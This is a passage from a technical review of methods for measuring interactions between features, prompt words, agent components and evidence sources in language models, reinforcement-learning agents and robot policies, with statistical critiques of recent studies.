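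The features can also be parts of the model, such as attention heads, which transfer information between tokens. In another experiment, Butler and colleagues switched off random combinations of the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The value function was the model's accuracy on 120 history questions, and evaluating 5,000 combinations took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. The researchers used the results to choose which heads to remove, and the pruned model did better on new questions than one pruned with the additive method. This is stronger evidence than R² alone because it tests a decision that depends on the interactions.

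### Correcting the proxy's errors

Even with exact calculations, ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the network. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* proposes a correction, ProxySHAP, which uses the linearity of the indices:

index of the network = index of the trees + index of (network − trees)

ProxySHAP calculates the first part exactly, with a method that remains fast for deep trees, and estimates the second part by sampling. Sampling noise grows with the size of the sampled values, so if the trees fit well, the noise is smaller for the differences than for the original outputs. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX with few runs and lower errors than KernelSHAP-IQ with many runs.

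For pairs, though, the correction can add more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias. The paper recommends it mainly for fewer than 30 features. On medium-sized inputs, it helped only after more than 10,000 runs. For a prompt with hundreds of words, an analyst will often have to rely on the uncorrected trees.

Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, use a different proxy, a tensor network, which represents a huge table of numbers, such as the outputs for all 2^n combinations of n features, as a product of much smaller tables. Once they have fitted it to the model, they can compute a pair's Shapley interaction index without listing the backgrounds. They multiply all the other features by a common factor t and calculate the pair's contrast at several values of t. These results determine a polynomial whose coefficients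 contain the totals for each background size. Each pair takes 4(n − 1) evaluations of the proxy and no further runs of the original model.

If the proxy's output is within ε of the model's for every combination, a Shapley value is wrong by at most 2ε and a pair's index by at most 4ε, because a contrast combines four outputs. Interactions are often smaller than single-feature effects, so the same error matters more for them. Heidari and colleagues compared their estimates with exact values for a neural network trained on diabetes data. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional, was 0.994 for single features, 0.637 for pairs and 0.143 for sets of three. They did not test language models.

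Heidari and Rabusseau adapt the method to graphs by giving the tensor network the same connections as the input. On molecules, the single-node scores had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to exact Shapley values with as few as 50 runs of the model. They use the proxy's R² to judge how accurate its scores are. This is reasonable for scores that depend on most of the variation in the output, but a single pair may contribute very little of that variation.

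### A good fit with one pair missing

Suppose each of 200 words has an average effect of 1 on the output, and the only interaction is between one pair of words, with a contrast of 2 in every background. The Fourier coefficients of the single words and of the pair then all have size 1/2. Under random masking, each coefficient contributes its square to the variance of the output, so the words contribute 50 in total and the pair contributes 0.25. A proxy that misses only the interaction still has an R² of 0.995. It predicts the outputs of masked prompts almost perfectly but gives the pair a contrast of 0 instead of 2.

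Besides the problems that come with masking any single word, the masked prompts are a poor sample of the prompts people write. When each of 1,000 words has an even chance of being present, nearly all masks leave between 450 and 550 words. The complete prompt is far outside this range, and so is any prompt with only two words masked. SPEX and ProxySPEX therefore estimate how two words interact when about half of the other words are missing. An interaction that is large under these conditions may be small in the complete prompt, where other words supply the same information.

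Exact calculation doesn't remove this dependence on context. In their study of prompt templates, discussed in the section on baselines, Qin and colleagues used questions short enough to test every combination of words. One question about animals that don't lay eggs has 13 words including its answer options, which gives 8,192 masked versions. Sampling noise therefore can't explain why some interactions reversed sign when the template changed. When the model's answer changed as well, only 3% to 7% of the large interactions kept their sign and stayed between half and twice their original size.

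Qin and colleagues interpret the interactions as the model's inference patterns, partly because the interactions sum to the model's output for every masked prompt. This exact match is no evidence for their interpretation, because any table of outputs can be written as such a sum. Their finding that the largest 3% to 5% of the interactions closely reproduce the outputs is more informative, since most arbitrary tables could not be approximated this well with so few interactions.

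They also compared prompt sensitivity across 50 open models. Models with supervised fine-tuning were less sensitive than base models, larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones, and dense models were less sensitive than those that use only some of their parameters for each token. Adding worked examples to the prompt also reduced sensitivity. In all four cases, the improvement came mainly from interactions among only a few words, which were already the most stable, and this is encouraging for experiments on pairs.

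An experimenter who already knows which two cues to study doesn't need a proxy. Testing four natural versions of each of 1,000 prompts takes 4,000 runs, compared with 31,488 for SPEX on one 100-word prompt. Each prompt yields its own contrast, and the spread of the contrasts shows how much the interaction depends on the rest of the text. If their standard deviation is 2, the standard error of their mean is about 0.06.

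SPEX and ProxySPEX are more useful when nobody knows which of the many thousands of pairs to examine. The strongest pairs they find will tend to look stronger than they are, because a pair is more likely to rank highly if errors inflated its estimate. An experimenter should therefore write the four natural versions for the most promising pairs and measure their contrasts again on prompts not used in the search.

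## Reinforcement learning and robot policies: interactions in actions and in outcomes

A robot or a game-playing program acts many times, and each action changes the inputs it receives next, whereas a sentiment classifier reads a sentence once and gives it a score. The robot or program's policy is a function, often a neural network, that maps the current state to a probability for each possible action. In reinforcement learning, the program, or agent, learns its policy from rewards by trial and error. The return is the total reward it collects from a given state onwards. Two cues can therefore interact in their effect on the agent's next action, on the return, or on both.

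### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes three things to explain about an agent: behaviour (the probability of an action), outcome (the expected return) and prediction (an estimate of that return). In the paper's example, a self-driving car follows road signs. At the first junction, it follows a sign to the right, although the route to the left is just as short. The sign therefore affects the car's behaviour there but not the outcome.

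Each target has its own value function. Here x is the state under study, X is a state drawn at random from those the agent visits, and S is the set of features the agent can see.

- Behaviour: v(S) = E[π(X, a) | X_S = x_S], where π(X, a) is the probability of action a in state X.
- Outcome: v(S) = the expected return from x if the agent uses these averaged probabilities whenever it is in x, and its normal policy in every other state.
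- Prediction: v(S) = E[r(X) | X_S = x_S], where r(X) is the estimated return from state X.

All three use conditional averaging and weight each state by how often the agent visits it. Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional averaging to marginal averaging, which can combine feature values into states that don't exist, although their framework allows either.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) introduced the distinction between outcome and prediction. In one of the paper's grid worlds, the agent starts in one of two squares in the bottom row and reaches the goal by moving north twice. The agent loses 1 point per move and gains 10 for reaching the goal, so the return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the row above. The best move from every square is north.

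An observer who knows neither coordinate predicts a return of 8.5, because the agent is equally likely to be in any of the four squares. For an agent in the bottom row, learning x leaves the prediction at 8.5 and learning y lowers it to 8. The y-coordinate therefore has a Shapley value of −0.5, although the agent would go north and get 8 points whichever coordinates it could see. Both coordinates have Shapley values of zero for behaviour and outcome.

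In noughts and crosses, by contrast, an optimal agent always draws against a perfect opponent, so the predicted return is zero in every position and every square has a Shapley value of zero for that prediction. But when the agent has to block a winning move, the opponent's two marks have the highest Shapley values for the outcome. Researchers had previously explained agents by applying Shapley values to return estimates, but these examples show that the resulting scores need not describe what the agent does or achieves.

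### The same value functions give interaction contrasts

This work attributes behaviour, outcomes and predictions to single features and reports no interaction scores. But the interaction contrast needs only four values of v, which can be computed from the value functions. In the first grid world, the contrast for prediction is 8 − 8.5 − 8 + 8.5 = 0, so the −0.5 is entirely a main effect.

Another grid world from Beechey and colleagues does have interactions. The agent should go east in square 1 and north everywhere else. Moves and the goal have the same rewards as before, and a blocked move loses the agent a point and leaves it where it is. The agent starts in square 1 or 2, so it visits square 1 half as often as each of squares 2, 3 and 4 and never visits square 5. The table shows the values for square 1. The predictions are calculated from the returns of 6, 7, 8 and 9 in the four squares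 the agent visits.

| Coordinates known | Probability of going east | Expected return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.14 | 0 | 7.71 |
| y only | 0.33 | 4 | 6.67 |
| x only | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| both | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Interaction contrast | −0.19 | −4 | +1.05 |

The x-coordinate alone identifies square 1, while the y-coordinate leaves squares 1 and 2 possible. Once x is known, y adds nothing, so each contrast equals the effect of y alone with its sign reversed. Knowing y makes the agent more likely to go east and raises its return, but lowers the prediction because it rules out the squares nearest the goal. The two coordinates therefore have a negative interaction for the outcome and a positive one for the prediction.

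Two features can have a positive contrast even when they are no more useful together than one is alone. In square 2, where the agent should go north, the return is 6.83 with neither coordinate, 6.5 with y, 7 with x and 7 with both. The contrast is +0.33 because y alone misleads the agent and adding x corrects this.

As with x₁ + x₂ earlier, conditional averaging can produce interactions that the policy does not have. At the second junction in the road-sign example, the sign points left and gives a distance of 2 miles. A correct turn leads to a return of 9, and a random turn leads to an expected return of 4. Suppose the policy reads only the direction. The 2-mile distance appears only with a left arrow, so the conditional value function gives the distance alone a return of 9, and the contrast is 9 − 9 − 9 + 4 = −5. The marginal version gives the distance alone a return of 4, so the contrast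 is zero.

Exact calculation is practical only for small problems, because it requires an average over states for every set of features. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the value functions instead. To explain behaviour, the network receives states with some features hidden and learns to predict the original policy's action probabilities. Because it can't distinguish states that differ only in the hidden features, its best prediction is the average of the policy's action probabilities over those states, which is the conditional value function.

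In an 8-feature version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Training also converged in a 36-feature version with at least 280 billion states, but Beechey and Şimşek could not check those results against exact values.

A trained network of this kind could provide the contrast for any pair of features, but measuring interactions requires more accuracy than the benchmark suggests. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. If the errors in the four values that make up the contrast are independent, the contrast's error is about 0.2, as large as the behaviour contrast in the table. The same paper proposes a faster method that learns Shapley values directly from sampled states. It halved the training time in a test on behaviour, but it provides no value function from which to calculate a contrast.

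### Additive steps can produce an interaction in the outcome

Suppose an agent succeeds at each step of a task with probability .7 when neither of two cues is present, .8 when either one is present and .9 when both are. The contrast is .9 − .8 − .8 + .7 = 0, so the cues are additive at each step. If the task succeeds only when five independent steps all succeed, the probabilities of completing it are about .168, .328, .328 and .590, and the contrast is about +.10.

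The first cue raises task success by .160 and the second by another .263, although each adds .1 at every step. An increase from .8 to .9 matters more because the other four steps are also more likely to succeed. As with logits and probabilities in the first section, the contrast depends on which output we measure. Here it also depends on the length of the task:

| Steps that must all succeed | Neither cue | Either cue | Both cues | Contrast |
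|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .700 | .800 | .900 | 0 |
| 2 | .490 | .640 | .810 | +.020 |
| 5 | .168 | .328 | .590 | +.103 |
| 10 | .028 | .107 | .349 | +.162 |
| 20 | .001 | .012 | .122 | +.099 |
| 50 | .000 | .000 | .005 | +.005 |

With 50 steps the contrast almost disappears because the agent nearly always fails. The sign changes if the agent has two attempts at a single step and needs only one success. The probabilities are then .91, .96, .96 and .99, and the contrast is −.02.

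An experimenter who measures only task success can't tell whether a positive contrast comes from the policy or from the need to complete several steps. Recording success at each step helps, but only attempts that completed the earlier steps reach the later ones. By the fifth step, the experimenter may be comparing agents in different situations across the four conditions.

### Interactions between phases of a robot task

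*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) measures interactions in task success for OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that controls a robot arm. The policy has four inputs: images from a camera facing the scene, images from a camera on the robot's wrist, the robot's readings of its own position, and a written instruction. Kim and Park used 30 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, ten each from its Spatial, Object and Goal sets.

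For each task, the researchers recorded one successful attempt and divided it into three to six phases at points where the robot's movements changed. A block is one input during one phase, such as the wrist camera during phase 2, so a task has between 12 and 24 blocks. To remove a block, they replaced its input with an average image, average position readings or an empty instruction. The simulation then continued to the end, so a mistake in an early phase could change what the cameras recorded later.

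The value function V(S) is the probability that the task succeeds when only the blocks in S keep their real inputs. For an earlier block i and a later block j, the interaction is

I(i, j) = E[V(S ∪ {i, j}) − V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S ∪ {j}) + V(S)]

where the average is over sampled backgrounds S of other blocks. Kim and Park sampled 32 backgrounds for each pair and represented the different background sizes evenly.

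The paper calls I a context-averaged finite-difference effect and states that it does not approximate the Shapley interaction index, without explaining the difference further. The two are at least closely related, because the Shapley interaction index also gives every background size the same total weight. If all sizes are equally likely to be sampled, and all sets of the same size are equally likely, the expected value of I equals the index. The paper doesn't specify how sets of a given size are chosen, so the weights may differ. The estimates are also rough. A task with five phases has 20 blocks and 19 possible background sizes, which leaves fewer than two samples per size.

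Picking the strongest pairs from such estimates exaggerates their strength, as with the proxies for long prompts. Kim and Park therefore selected five pairs per task, three with strong interactions and two with interactions near zero, and remeasured each pair on 32 new backgrounds.

| Pairs selected as | Number | Mean interaction on new backgrounds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 52 | +0.182 | 0.136 to 0.226 |
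| negative | 38 | −0.066 | −0.106 to −0.029 |
| near zero | 60 | +0.006 | −0.009 to 0.021 |

The positive interactions mostly stayed positive. The negative ones were still negative on average, but individual pairs kept their sign less consistently. The strongest positive interaction was between the wrist camera in an earlier phase and the position readings in a later one.

Kim and Park interpret positive interactions as a sign that the two blocks complement each other. The blocks do complement each other in their effect on success, but that doesn't mean the network combines them. According to the paper, the policy chooses its actions from the current inputs only, so inputs from different phases never enter the network together and must interact through the task.

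The need to complete both phases could be enough to produce this interaction, even if each input affects only its own phase. Suppose each of two phases succeeds with probability 0.9 with its real input and 0.5 with the replacement, regardless of the other phase. Overall success is then 0.81 with both real inputs, 0.45 with one and 0.25 with neither, which gives a contrast of 0.81 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.25 = +0.16. This is close to the measured average of +0.182.

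The paper's most prominent interaction result concerns the 1,046 pairs with negative interaction estimates. In these pairs, the later block raised success by an average of 0.025 when the earlier block was intact and 0.082, about 3.3 times as much, when the earlier block was replaced. The difference of 0.057 is the average interaction with its sign reversed. Because the researchers selected these pairs for their negative interactions, the later block's effect had to be larger when the earlier block was replaced.

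The size of the difference is also doubtful, because it must come mostly from the original estimates. Only 150 pairs were measured again, and the 38 selected as strongly negative averaged just −0.066 on new backgrounds. The average over all 1,046 pairs should be much closer to zero than that, so noise in the original estimates probably accounts for a good part of the 0.057.

A separate analysis compares success with the path of the robot's arm. In 62.5% of the negatively interacting pairs that qualified, the later input compensated for the loss of the earlier one without bringing the arm back towards its original path. This shows that a robot can recover the outcome without recovering its original behaviour. Kim and Park caution that their measure of compensation is the sign-reversed interaction contrast with all other blocks present, so it isn't independent evidence of a negative interaction.

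Whether we measure behaviour or outcome also affects which inputs appear important. Kim and Park ranked the blocks by their Shapley values for task success and, separately, by how much replacing them changed the robot's next action. They then replaced the highest-ranked blocks and scored each ranking by the resulting loss of success, with higher scores being better. The ranking by task success scored 0.810, and the ranking by change in action scored 0.670.

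The ranking of single blocks was fairly stable when the researchers used grey, blurred or noisy images instead of average images, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82. However, they measured interactions only with average images and used one starting position per task. The new backgrounds therefore test whether the interactions are robust to sampling noise, but not whether they would change with a different replacement or arrangement of the objects.

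## Five components of a language-model agent tested in all 32 combinations

A language-model agent works on a task in several steps, and its developers usually add components such as a search tool or a memory. An experimenter can switch each component on or off, as Kim and Park did with the inputs to their robot policy, but there are often few enough components to test every combination. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, did this with five:

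- Planning (P): an instruction to plan before each action.
- Tool use (T): commands to search, look up a keyword and submit an answer.
- Memory (M): an instruction to keep track of what the agent has found and what is missing.
- Structured reasoning (SR): a fixed format for the reasoning at each step.
- Reflection (R): questions about progress for the agent to answer after each step.

Each component is a block of text in the prompt, and switching it off deletes the block. The main experiment ran all 32 combinations on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, with 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. GSM8K scores are the share of correct answers, while HotpotQA scores measure each answer's word overlap with the correct one, from 0 to 1. Liu repeated 16 of the combinations on HotpotQA with ten random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. The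 other full experiments each used one seed.

Adding components often made the agent worse. Across the ten seeds, tool use alone scored .233 on HotpotQA and all five components together scored .177 (p = .023). On GSM8K, tool use alone scored .22 and all five .24, but tool use with structured reasoning and reflection scored .43. Liu concludes that in every setting tested, some smaller set of components matched or beat the full agent. This finding is weak evidence where it rests on one seed, because the best of 31 noisy scores will usually beat the full agent's score even if all the combinations are equally good. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the best combination scored .441 and the full agent .372, but tool use alone scored .369. For Claude Haiku 4.5, tool use alone scored .396 and the full agent .398.

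With all 32 scores available, Liu could compute exact Shapley values:

| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +.177 | +.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +.028 | +.023 |
| Reflection | +.004 | +.065 |
| Memory | −.016 | +.015 |
| Planning | −.029 | −.057 |

Tool use has the largest value in both columns, partly because its block also contains the command for submitting an answer. Liu acknowledges that the Shapley value for tool use therefore combines the benefit of searching with the benefit of having access to the answer format.

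To control for prompt length, Liu replaced two or four components with meaningless padding of the same length. The score fell to about .03, and Liu infers that content, not length, causes the interference. The control gives limited support for this, because .03 is close to the .047 scored by an agent with no components, which suggests that the padding replaced the tool block as well. Testing whether extra text harms an agent that has tools would require combining tool use with padding.

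### One seed and ten seeds

In the first seed, with tool use on and planning and memory off, the contrast of structured reasoning and reflection is

.271 − .217 − .212 + .284 = +.126

Each component alone lowers the score of the tool-using agent by about .07, but the two together lower it by only .013. The ten-seed means give a much smaller contrast:

.220 − .215 − .193 + .233 = +.045

Each of these four means has its own sampling error. If the errors are independent, their variances add, including those of the means we subtract. The standard deviations across seeds were .027, .044, .028 and .039, so the standard error of the contrast is

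√[(.027² + .044² + .028² + .039²) / 10] ≈ .022

The contrast is therefore only about two standard errors from zero. For a single seed the standard error is about .07, so even +.126 was weak evidence. The effect of adding reflection to tool use is −.040, and its standard error is only .015 because it combines just two means.

The assumption that the combinations vary independently between seeds is an approximation. Liu's paired test of tool use against the full agent implies that their difference had a standard deviation of .064 across seeds, almost exactly what independence predicts. For tool use with and without reflection, the standard deviation of the difference is about .037 instead of the predicted .048, so some combinations rise and fall together.

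*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that in a balanced experiment an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect. If it is also half as large, estimating it with the same relative precision takes 16 times as many observations. In Liu's design, the contrast averaged over all eight backgrounds has twice the standard error of a main effect. The contrast at a single background uses only four of the 32 scores, so its standard error is 5.7 times that of a main effect. If the true contrast is +.045, detecting it with 80% probability at the usual 5% level would take about 20 seeds.

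Reflection significantly lowered the score when added to tool use alone (p = .008) but made almost no difference when structured reasoning was also present (+.005). Testing for an interaction requires the standard error of the difference between these two effects, which is the contrast of +.045. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns that people often infer an interaction just because one effect is significant and another isn't.

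The ten-seed results allow the same comparison for two other pairs, again with tool use on and the remaining components off:

| Pair | First seed | Ten-seed mean | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured reasoning and reflection | +.126 | +.045 | .022 |
| Memory and reflection | +.096 | +.006 | .023 |
| Planning and structured reasoning | +.010 | −.023 | .025 |

All three contrasts fell, partly because tool use alone scored .284 in the first seed but .233 on average. This score enters each contrast with a plus sign, so its chance high value in the first seed raised all three by .051.

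The largest estimates tend to shrink when measured again, as with the strongest pairs picked from the proxies and the robot tasks. *Interaction analyses* (2019) notes that small samples tend to overestimate effects, and that the overestimate grows as power falls. The ten-seed mean includes the seed in which the interaction first appeared. The other nine seeds average about +.036, or 1.5 standard errors from zero.

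Liu's main example of a component whose effect changes sign also comes from the first seed. In that seed, adding structured reasoning to tool use alone lowered the score by .068, but adding it to planning, tool use and reflection raised the score by .094, from .160 to .254. Across ten seeds, the loss with tool use alone was only .018, and the four-component combination averaged .170, down from .254 in the first seed. If the three-component score had stayed at .160, the gain from adding structured reasoning would have been .010.

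### Why the additive model predicts better

Liu fitted two models to the 32 HotpotQA scores from the first seed. The main-effects model, which has a constant and one effect per component, had an R² of .916. Adding a term for each of the ten pairs raised R² only to .937. The main-effects model was better at predicting scores left out of the fitting, with an R² of .872 against .748. Liu concludes that the interference is primarily additive and that developers can assess each component independently, but also warns that whether a component helps depends on which others are present.

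Dividing up the variance removes most of the apparent conflict. Because the design is balanced, each term has its own share:

| Terms | Share of the variance in the 32 scores |
|---|---|
| Tool use | 86.1% |
| Planning | 3.7% |
| Memory | 1.2% |
| Structured reasoning and reflection | 0.6% |
| All ten pairs | 2.1% |
| All larger sets | 6.3% |

Tool use alone accounts for most of the overall R² of .916. Among the 16 combinations that include it, a main-effects model of the other four components explains only 37% of the variance. As in the earlier example of 200 words with one interacting pair, a main-effects model can have a high overall R² and still miss a real interaction. In the first seed, with tool use on, reflection lowered the score by .032 on average without structured reasoning and raised it by .048 on average with structured reasoning. The term for reflection and structured reasoning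 and the three-way term that adds tool use describe this reversal, but they account for only 0.8% and 2.0% of the total variance.

The pairwise model does worse on held-out scores because it fits 16 values, a constant and 15 effects, to only 32 observations. In a balanced design with one observation per combination, leaving out a score and refitting the model multiplies the error for that score by 1/(1 − k/32), where k is the number of fitted values. The squared error grows by a factor of about 1.5 for the main-effects model (k = 6) and 4 for the pairwise model (k = 16). The unexplained shares of variance rise from .084 and .063 to about .128 and .252, which matches the reported held-out R² values of .872 and .748. To match the main-effects model on held-out scores, the pairwise model would have needed an R² of about .968 on the full data.

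The test evaluates all ten pair terms together, so it can miss one real interaction if the other nine terms are useless. Adding only the three-way term for tool use, structured reasoning and reflection to the main effects raises the held-out R² from .872 to .894. That isn't a fair test either, because we chose the term after seeing the data.

Noise could also explain the departures from additivity. For the 16 combinations with tool use, the main-effects model leaves a residual standard deviation of .038, about the same as the typical variation of one combination between seeds. Liu also compared a component's effect in a smaller set and in a larger one in 325 cases, and the component did better in the larger set in 56% of them. An additive agent with noisy scores would give about 50%, which lies within the 95% interval of 43% to 66%. The first seed therefore can't establish whether the components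 interact.

### A three-way dividend of +.175

Without tool use, the first-seed contrast of structured reasoning and reflection is .054 − .099 − .050 + .047 = −.048. Subtracting this from +.126, the same contrast with tool use, gives the Harsanyi dividend of the three components, which Liu reports as +.175 with a 95% interval from +.004 to +.352. The paper's abstract calls the second and third components self-reflection and retrieval, but its definitions and prompts describe structured reasoning and reflection.

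Liu presents the result as exploratory, pending confirmation with more seeds. The interval comes from resampling the 100 questions within one seed, so it doesn't include variation between seeds or correct for selecting the largest interaction in the data. The reported p-value of .027 is one-sided; the two-sided value would be about .054. One of the two contrasts that make up the dividend, the one with tool use on, has in effect been measured again and fell to +.045. If the other contrast stayed at −.048, the dividend would be about +.093.

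There is little evidence of the synergy in other settings. Liu found a dividend of only about +.01 on GSM8K. For the 70-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, the published scores give a contrast of −.022 with tool use and +.032 without it, so the dividend is −.054. These results also come from single seeds.

### Compiler feedback and search in a Lean agent

A clearer interaction appears in an experiment on agents that translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on GPT-5.2 on 400 theorems, using all eight combinations of three tools: Lean compiler feedback, a search for definitions, and drafts by a specialised translation model. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two language models judged that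 it had the right meaning.

| Tools | No drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feedback nor search | 19.75% | 24.50% |
| Search only | 33.00% | 36.00% |
| Feedback only | 61.25% | 58.75% |
| Feedback and search | 62.00% | 60.50% |
| Contrast of feedback and search | −12.50 points | −9.75 points |

The average contrast is −11.1 points. Search added 12.4 points without compiler feedback and 1.2 points with it. Zhang and colleagues explain that both tools use the same Lean installation, so error messages can supply much of what a search would find. Consistent with this explanation, adding search to feedback reduced compiler calls from 1,496 to 1,050 in the runs without drafts.

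The paper gives confidence intervals only for main effects. The main effect of search is 6.8 ± 3.2 points. Doubling the width of that interval gives a rough interval of −11.1 ± 6.4 points for the interaction between feedback and search, which excludes zero. By the same rule, the interaction between feedback and drafts, −5.9 points, is too uncertain to establish. The contrasts for feedback and search also stay negative when we convert the percentages to logits, so their sign doesn't depend on which of the two scales we use.

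For the combination without tools, Zhang and colleagues used a single response from GPT-5.2, while every other combination ran in a loop of up to 24 steps. Adding the first tool therefore also adds the loop, and the contrast of −12.5 includes this difference. The contrast of −9.75 is the better estimate of how the two tools interact, because all four of its combinations include drafts and run in the loop.

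Papers also scale interactions differently. Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, tested four features of a system that answers questions from documents. Checking answers for completeness raised their quality by 0.51 points on a five-point scale when the system did not use the table of contents to find pages, and by 0.27 points when it did. The difference between these effects is −0.24, but Chong reports −0.12, following a convention in factorial statistics that halves the difference. This was the only one of eleven interactions whose 95% interval excluded zero. If no interactions existed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 43% chance of at least one such result.

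### Half of a four-factor design

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, studied four additions to a coding agent that writes input files for a geophysics simulator: retrieval (R), a check that stops the agent from finishing with an invalid file (S), a validator the agent can call while working (X), and a memory of useful conventions (M). To save compute, they ran only eight of the 16 combinations, three times each, and scored the files by their similarity to correct ones:

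| Additions | Mean score | Additions | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | .910 | X and M | .921 |
| R and M | .885 | R and X | .893 |
| S and M | .919 | S and X | .917 |
| R and S | .857 | all four | .885 |

Every combination has an even number of additions. If we code "on" as +1 and "off" as −1, the product of all four codes is always +1, which means that R × S always equals X × M. The column of signs that estimates the interaction of R and S is therefore identical to the column for X and M. We can check this by averaging the scores in each of the four groups:

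- R and S: .871 (both) − .889 (R only) − .918 (S only) + .9155 (neither) = −.0205
- X and M: .903 (both) − .905 (X only) − .902 (M only) + .8835 (neither) = −.0205

The two calculations combine the same eight scores with the same signs, and the result estimates the sum of the two interactions. It could mean that R and S have a contrast of −.02 and X and M have none, or that the contrasts are −.10 and +.08. More runs of the same eight combinations would make the sum more precise but couldn't separate its parts. Statisticians call such effects confounded or aliased. The half-fraction leaves three pairs of interactions confounded:

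- R × S with X × M
- R × X with S × M
- R × M with S × X

*Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) shows the same pattern in a chemical experiment with four factors in eight runs. The half-fraction that Ho and colleagues use still separates main effects from two-way interactions, and they use it mainly for main effects. But they argue for a factorial design on the grounds that testing one addition at a time would miss a case in which R and S help only when combined. The half-fraction can't identify that case without assuming that X and M don't interact. It also can't measure the effect of one addition with the others held fixed, because that requires two combinations that differ only in that addition, and any two combinations in the half-fraction differ in at least two.

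Confounding is more troublesome when one of the paired interactions is likely to exist. For example, S and X run the same validity check at different times, so they probably overlap, and their interaction is confounded with that of R and M. An experimenter who expects an interaction should assign the factors so that it is confounded with one that is unlikely to exist, or run the missing combinations.

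With five factors, a half-fraction of 16 combinations can keep all two-way interactions separate from one another, but each is confounded with a three-way interaction. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) recommends this design, called Resolution V, for functions without interactions among three or more factors. The confounding matters when three-way interactions are not negligible, as in Liu's first-seed scores. The average contrast of planning and memory is +.018 over all 32 combinations, but +.067 over the 16 with an odd number of components and −.031 over the 16 with an even number. The two halves differ because each mixes the contrast with the three-way interaction of tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, which enters them with opposite signs.

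## Source and content of evidence as two cues in an agent's choice of action

An agent's prompt often contains conflicting evidence. For example, a current record may list two bags for a passenger, while an old note lists four. Each statement has content, which favours a particular action, and a source, which may or may not be a valid basis for the choice. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, measured how these two cues combine.

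Each of their 450 tasks has a fixed set of tools and eight removable pieces of context, such as the user's request, a database record or an outside note. They wrote 250 of the tasks and adapted the rest from two benchmarks of tool use. In each task they examined three targets: the correct tool and the correct values for two of its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. A target's score is the sum of the log-odds of its tokens:

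v = Σ [log q − log(1 − q)]

where q is the probability the model gives to a token of the target after the tokens before it. Calculating this score requires access to token probabilities, so the main experiments used four open models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and Llama-3.3-70B, which dates from 2024.

### A two-by-two design

Liao and colleagues added one statement to a prompt that already contained all the evidence for the target and no unauthorised evidence against it. The statement either supported the target or competed with it, and a label marked its source as trusted or untrusted. Under a policy in the prompt, user requests, current records and explicit rules could decide the action, but outside notes and outdated records could not. For example, when the target was the tool for exchanging items, the supporting statement was that the customer had requested an exchange,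 and the competing statement named the tool for cancelling the order.

| Statement | Change in score, trusted | Change in score, untrusted | Trusted minus untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| supports the target | +.448 | −.052 | +.500 |
| competes with the target | −2.079 | −1.098 | −.981 |

Liao and colleagues count the effect of a competing statement as a drop in score, so the authority gap is .500 for supporting statements and .981 for competing ones, a difference of .481 (95% interval .413 to .550). On average, the source label mattered about twice as much for competing statements as for supporting ones.

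They treat this comparison as secondary because the supporting and competing statements are different sentences. A supporting statement repeats information already in the prompt, so it can add little, while a competing one introduces a new answer. In another version of the experiment, they removed one piece of supporting evidence and then restored it. Restoring it raised the score by 45.8 with a trusted source and 44.6 with an untrusted one, about a hundred times the gain from a trusted supporting statement in the table.

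A cleaner control changes only the source label of a competing statement already in the prompt. The researchers measured how much the target's score recovered when they removed the statement. The recovery was 1.15 greater when the label was "trusted" (interval .97 to 1.33), and the difference was positive in all four models tested. The wording can't explain this result, because the statement was the same under both labels. But the control corresponds to the gap of .981, not to the difference of .481, so it shows that the source of a competing statement matters, not whether it matters more than the source of a supporting one.

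### Comparing sizes and comparing effects

The difference of .481 is not the interaction contrast of the two cues, although the paper calls it an interaction. The contrast uses the scores with their original signs:

.448 − (−.052) − (−2.079) + (−1.098) = 1.481

The trusted label raises the target's score by .500 when the statement supports the target and lowers it by .981 when the statement competes, so the two effects differ by 1.481. Liao and colleagues reverse the sign of the competing scores first, so they compare the sizes of the effects, which differ by .481. If a model gave trusted statements the same extra weight in both directions, the sizes would not differ, but the difference on the original scores would still be positive. On those scores, .481 is twice the size of the label's main effect, because the trusted label lowers the score by about .24 when averaged over both kinds of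 statement.

The two measures also give different pictures of the four models:

| Model | Support gap | Competition gap | Difference of gaps | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | .286 | .594 | .309 | .880 |
| Qwen3-30B | .404 | .531 | .127 | .935 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | .801 | .895 | .093 | 1.696 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | .507 | 1.903 | 1.396 | 2.410 |

Llama accounts for most of the average difference of gaps. The other three models average only .176, so the claim that source matters more for competing statements depends largely on Llama. The contrast is substantial in all four models.

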